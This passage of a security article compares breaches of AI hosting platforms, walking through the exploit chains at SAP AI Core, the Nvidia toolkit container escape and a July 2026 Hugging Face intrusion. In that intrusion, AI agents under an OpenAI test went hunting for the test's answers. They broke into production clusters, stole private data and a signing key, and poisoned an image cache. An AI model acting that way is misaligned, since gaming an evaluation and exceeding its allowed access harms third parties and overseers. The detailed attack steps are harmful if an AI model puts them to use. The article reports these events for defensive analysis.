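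This is better evidence of cross-tenant access than Wiz published for Hugging Face, because it covers every step and the only victim was Wiz.

Replicate deployed a full mitigation within 24 hours, according to *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a post by nickstenning on the company's blog. The company encrypted all its internal traffic and removed some network privileges from customers' containers. Either change would have made this attack much harder, but neither gave each customer a separate queue.

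### SAP AI Core

SAP, the German business software company, sells a service called AI Core for training and running models. Customers often give it passwords to their other cloud accounts so that it can fetch their data. Running a customer's code is part of the service, so Wiz signed up as an ordinary customer and submitted a job. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes five flaws that led from there to control of the cluster:

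1. **The network block.** A proxy in the researchers' pod stopped their code from reaching SAP's internal network. SAP didn't let customers run code as root, but it let them choose almost any other user number, including 1337, which belonged to the proxy. The proxy's own traffic was exempt from the block, so the researchers ran their code as user 1337 and could connect to whatever they liked.
2. **The log server.** A program that collected logs gave out its settings on request, and these included Amazon credentials. The credentials opened a store of logs from SAP's services and customers' pods.
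3. **The file stores.** Six shared file stores required no password. At least two held customers' code and training data, in folders labelled by customer number.
4. **Reading from the installer.** Tiller, an old tool for installing software on Kubernetes, accepted requests from anyone who could connect to it. It gave the researchers passwords for reading and changing the images in SAP's internal registry.
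5. **Writing to the installer.** Tiller also accepted instructions to install software. The researchers had it install a pod with administrator rights over the whole cluster.

As administrators, the researchers could read the secrets that customers had stored in AI Core. They retrieved the keys to their own Amazon, SAP and Docker accounts in plain text, and say they could have retrieved other customers' keys the same way. They also found a key that let them replace SAP's images in a Google registry.

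The network block was the main obstacle. Once the researchers got past it, several of the services behind it required no authentication. Wiz argues that the block's failure would have been a minor incident if SAP had secured those services. The block was a reasonable measure, but SAP had relied on it for nearly everything.

Wiz reported the flaws on 25 January 2024, and SAP opened a case two days later. On 16 February, SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the exposed secrets. Wiz bypassed that fix using two new flaws, which it reported on 28 February. SAP finished fixing all the flaws on 15 May, and Wiz published its findings on 17 July. Wiz says no customer data was compromised. Its researchers had listed customers' files, so this presumably means that nobody misused the data.

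### One Nvidia flaw at three clouds

None of these attacks required escaping a container, but later in 2024 Wiz found a way to do so at many companies at once.

AI models usually run on graphics processors, most of them made by Nvidia. A container can't normally use one, so hosting companies install the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which makes the processor and its supporting files available inside the container. The toolkit does this from the host machine while the container is starting, before all the usual restrictions are in place.

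The flaw, CVE-2024-0132, was in how the toolkit handled certain library files that came with the customer's image. It checked the location of every file first and then mounted them one at a time, meaning it made each one appear in a second place inside the container. Wiz built an image that changed the files between the check and the mounting:

1. The toolkit checks two items in a folder, finds that both are inside the container, and approves them.
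2. It mounts the first item, which is itself a folder. A link planted in the image redirects this mount, so the planted folder covers the one the toolkit has just checked.
3. It goes to mount the second item. Under the same name there is now a link to the top of the host machine's file system.
4. It follows the link, and all the host's files appear inside the container.

The container could read these files but not change them. It could also reach the socket that programs use to send commands to Docker, the software that starts containers on the host. The researchers used the socket to start a new container with full privileges, which gave them control of the host.

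Nvidia's first patch, in version 1.16.2, didn't fully fix the vulnerability. Wiz withheld the details until the complete fix was ready in version 1.17.4. In 2025 Wiz disclosed another escape in the same toolkit, CVE-2025-23266.

Wiz researchers Hillai Ben-Sasson and Andres Riancho used the 2024 flaw on more than ten cloud providers. Their 2025 talk, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, uses three of them as examples. At Microsoft's Azure Container Instances, the researchers reached no other tenant. At Replicate, they gained limited access to data, and the company detected them. At Paperspace, a service owned by DigitalOcean, they could reach every tenant's models, secrets and source code.

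The flaw was the same in all three places, so the differences came from what each company had put around the container. Slides by Ben-Sasson and Riancho show that at Replicate, the researchers searched the node's files and found the password to the central Redis queue. They had reached the same kind of shared queue in January 2024. Encrypting the traffic had protected the password on the network, but the node still needed a copy, which anyone who took over the node could read. The slides list customers' prompts and predictions under "potential impact".

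The Kubernetes credentials on Paperspace's node were much more valuable because they had broad powers. The slides show the researchers using them to list more than 700 nodes and fetch a registry password for what looks like Riancho's own test container. The credentials evidently weren't subject to Kubernetes' standard rule, which limits a node to the secrets its own pods use and would have kept the researchers to a small part of the service.

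It's less clear what protected Azure. A published summary of the talk praises Azure's architecture without describing it. A virtual machine for each customer would provide this protection. Wiz advises companies to assume that their containers have an undiscovered flaw and to add at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation.

Wiz's chief technology officer didn't have this evidence in April 2024, when he said that containers aren't a secure enough barrier between tenants. It also complicates the usual advice to use gVisor, Google's substitute kernel for running untrusted code. gVisor supports Nvidia's toolkit, and Wiz found that an attacker could use the flaw to mount the host's files inside a gVisor container too. Taking over the machine from there was harder on some versions of Linux.

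### Hugging Face's secrets incident in 2024

On 31 May 2024, less than two months after Wiz's post, Hugging Face announced that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces. It suspected that someone had read some of the secrets stored there, which are the passwords and keys that users give their apps. It cancelled the Hugging Face access tokens among them and advised users to replace their other keys. Hugging Face didn't explain how the intruder got in. The intrusion may have been connected to the registry flaw that Wiz had found in Spaces, but there is no public evidence that it was.

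### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's answers and went looking for them.

The agents got in through datasets, which they could upload like any customer because they had found working Hugging Face passwords that users had left exposed on the internet. Hugging Face has a service that opens uploaded datasets and shows their first rows. The machines or pods that do this are called workers.

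On 11 July, one agent uploaded a dataset in HDF5, a format that lets a file store its contents elsewhere. The dataset pointed to a file on the worker. The worker opened that file and returned its contents as if they were rows of data, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face checked the source of a dataset's data only if it was a web address.

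So far the agents had only read files. Later that day, they used a dataset's settings to run code. The settings could contain a template, which is text with blanks for a program to fill in. That program would also run commands written in the template. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers, according to OpenAI's technical report.

Their script then got the node's temporary credentials from Amazon's metadata service. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, the agents used them to impersonate the node, as Wiz had done in 2024.

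Acting as a node, the agents could request credentials for other programs' service accounts. One program, which attached storage to pods, had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. The agents used its account to create a pod with access to the host's files, took over the node, and spread to eleven nodes.

The agents also read the cluster's secrets, one of which held 136 keys. The secrets included a password for a connector that Hugging Face used across several clusters. The connector had full administrator rights by mistake, and according to Hugging Face, the agents used its password to take control of two clusters within a second. OpenAI describes administrator-level access to one cluster and a privileged pod in another. This happened less than 13 hours after the agents first ran code on a worker.

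Hugging Face's monitoring had picked up signs of the attack over a weekend, but didn't rate them serious enough to alert the engineers on call. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had closed the dataset flaws, rebuilt the affected nodes, begun replacing its secrets, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

### What the agents took

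The agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, according to the summary of Hugging Face's timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The datasets' names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, or with CyberGym, a similar one. The agents also read records of customers' searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or apps.

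OpenAI describes individual thefts in more detail but gives no total. Its agents downloaded a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive and a user's private 731-megabyte CyberGym file. They also read rows from private datasets, including ten protected rows from a dataset used to evaluate models. All of this data may come from Hugging Face's five datasets, but the two accounts don't match closely enough to confirm that. The agents put some of the private data in public datasets on the Hub, after encrypting at least the smaller archive.

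They also took Hugging Face's own property, including four private code repositories. They proposed a change to the source code in one private repository, but it never went into use.

The agents' goal probably did more than the barriers to limit the theft of customer content. To get the larger CyberGym file, they forged an identity token with a signing key from Hugging Face's production systems. An attacker trying to steal a bank's private model might have used the same key.

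### How the 2024 and 2026 attacks compare

Wiz got in by uploading a pickle model and asking the Inference API to load it, while the agents uploaded datasets and exploited flaws in the software that read them. Removing every pickle file from the Hub would not have kept the agents out. But in both cases Hugging Face automatically opened a stranger's file in a pod, and the file could make the pod run code.

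The next steps, from the metadata service to the node's identity, were almost identical. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, as quoted by skybrian, lists "exposed cloud metadata" among the weaknesses. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked pods' access to the metadata service across the whole cluster only after the intrusion.

A node's identity on its own seems to have given less access in 2026 than in 2024. Wiz had used it to list every pod in the cluster and read its own pod's secrets. When one of OpenAI's agents tried something similar, the cluster let it see the node and its pod but denied requests for wider lists or any secrets. That fits the stricter rules Kubernetes had introduced since 2024, although Hugging Face may also have added its own restrictions.

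Other agents got around the limit by using the account of a program with more permissions. Trinh and Nguyen had demonstrated this method on a test cluster in 2023, but they had granted the program those permissions themselves. In 2026, a program on a real company's cluster had enough permissions for the method to work.

The 2026 intrusion also shows one way to use a stolen signing key to get from a cluster's secrets to customers' private files. Wiz never explained how it took that step, so we can't tell whether it used a similar method.

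More than two years after Wiz recommended blocking access to the metadata service, a Hugging Face production cluster that opened strangers' files didn't have the block. No source shows that Hugging Face had left the hole Wiz found open all that time. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions neither Wiz nor 2024, and OpenAI's account of the intrusion doesn't place the dataset workers in the clusters Wiz had reached. Hugging Face may have blocked the metadata service for the Inference API in 2024 and overlooked the machines that handled datasets, or it may have built those machines later without the block.

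The block might not have been enough anyway. According to OpenAI, the agents read the connector's password with a worker's own service account, which they could have used without the metadata service.

Image registries, the target of Wiz's attack on Spaces, fared better at Hugging Face in 2026, when the company compared its published images with their expected digests and found no changes. Within OpenAI's systems, however, an agent carried out most of the attack that Wiz had only described. It made a store of downloaded images save the agent's image under a trusted image's name, so a machine requesting the trusted image could have received the doctored version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had run it.

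### The cases side by side

| Case | How the code got in | What failed | What the attacker could reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Inference API, 2024 | Pickle model | Pod could get the node's credentials | Its own pod's secrets and, Wiz later said, other customers' models | Details not published |
| Replicate, 2024 | Uploaded image | Shared pod network, unencrypted traffic to a shared queue | Customers' prompts and answers | Encrypted traffic, fewer network privileges |
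| SAP AI Core, 2024 | Ordinary customer job | Network block, internal services without passwords | Whole cluster, customers' files and cloud keys | All reported flaws fixed by 15 May 2024 |
| Nvidia flaw at Azure | Uploaded image | Container | No other tenant | Nvidia toolkit 1.17.4 |
| Nvidia flaw at Replicate | Uploaded image | Container, queue password on the node | Shared queue; limited exposure before detection | Same toolkit update |
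| Nvidia flaw at Paperspace | Uploaded image | Container, powerful cluster credentials on the node | All tenants' models, secrets and code | Same toolkit update |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Malicious dataset | Dataset software, metadata access, overly broad permissions | Several clusters; five customer datasets accessed | Dataset flaws closed, metadata blocked, credentials replaced |
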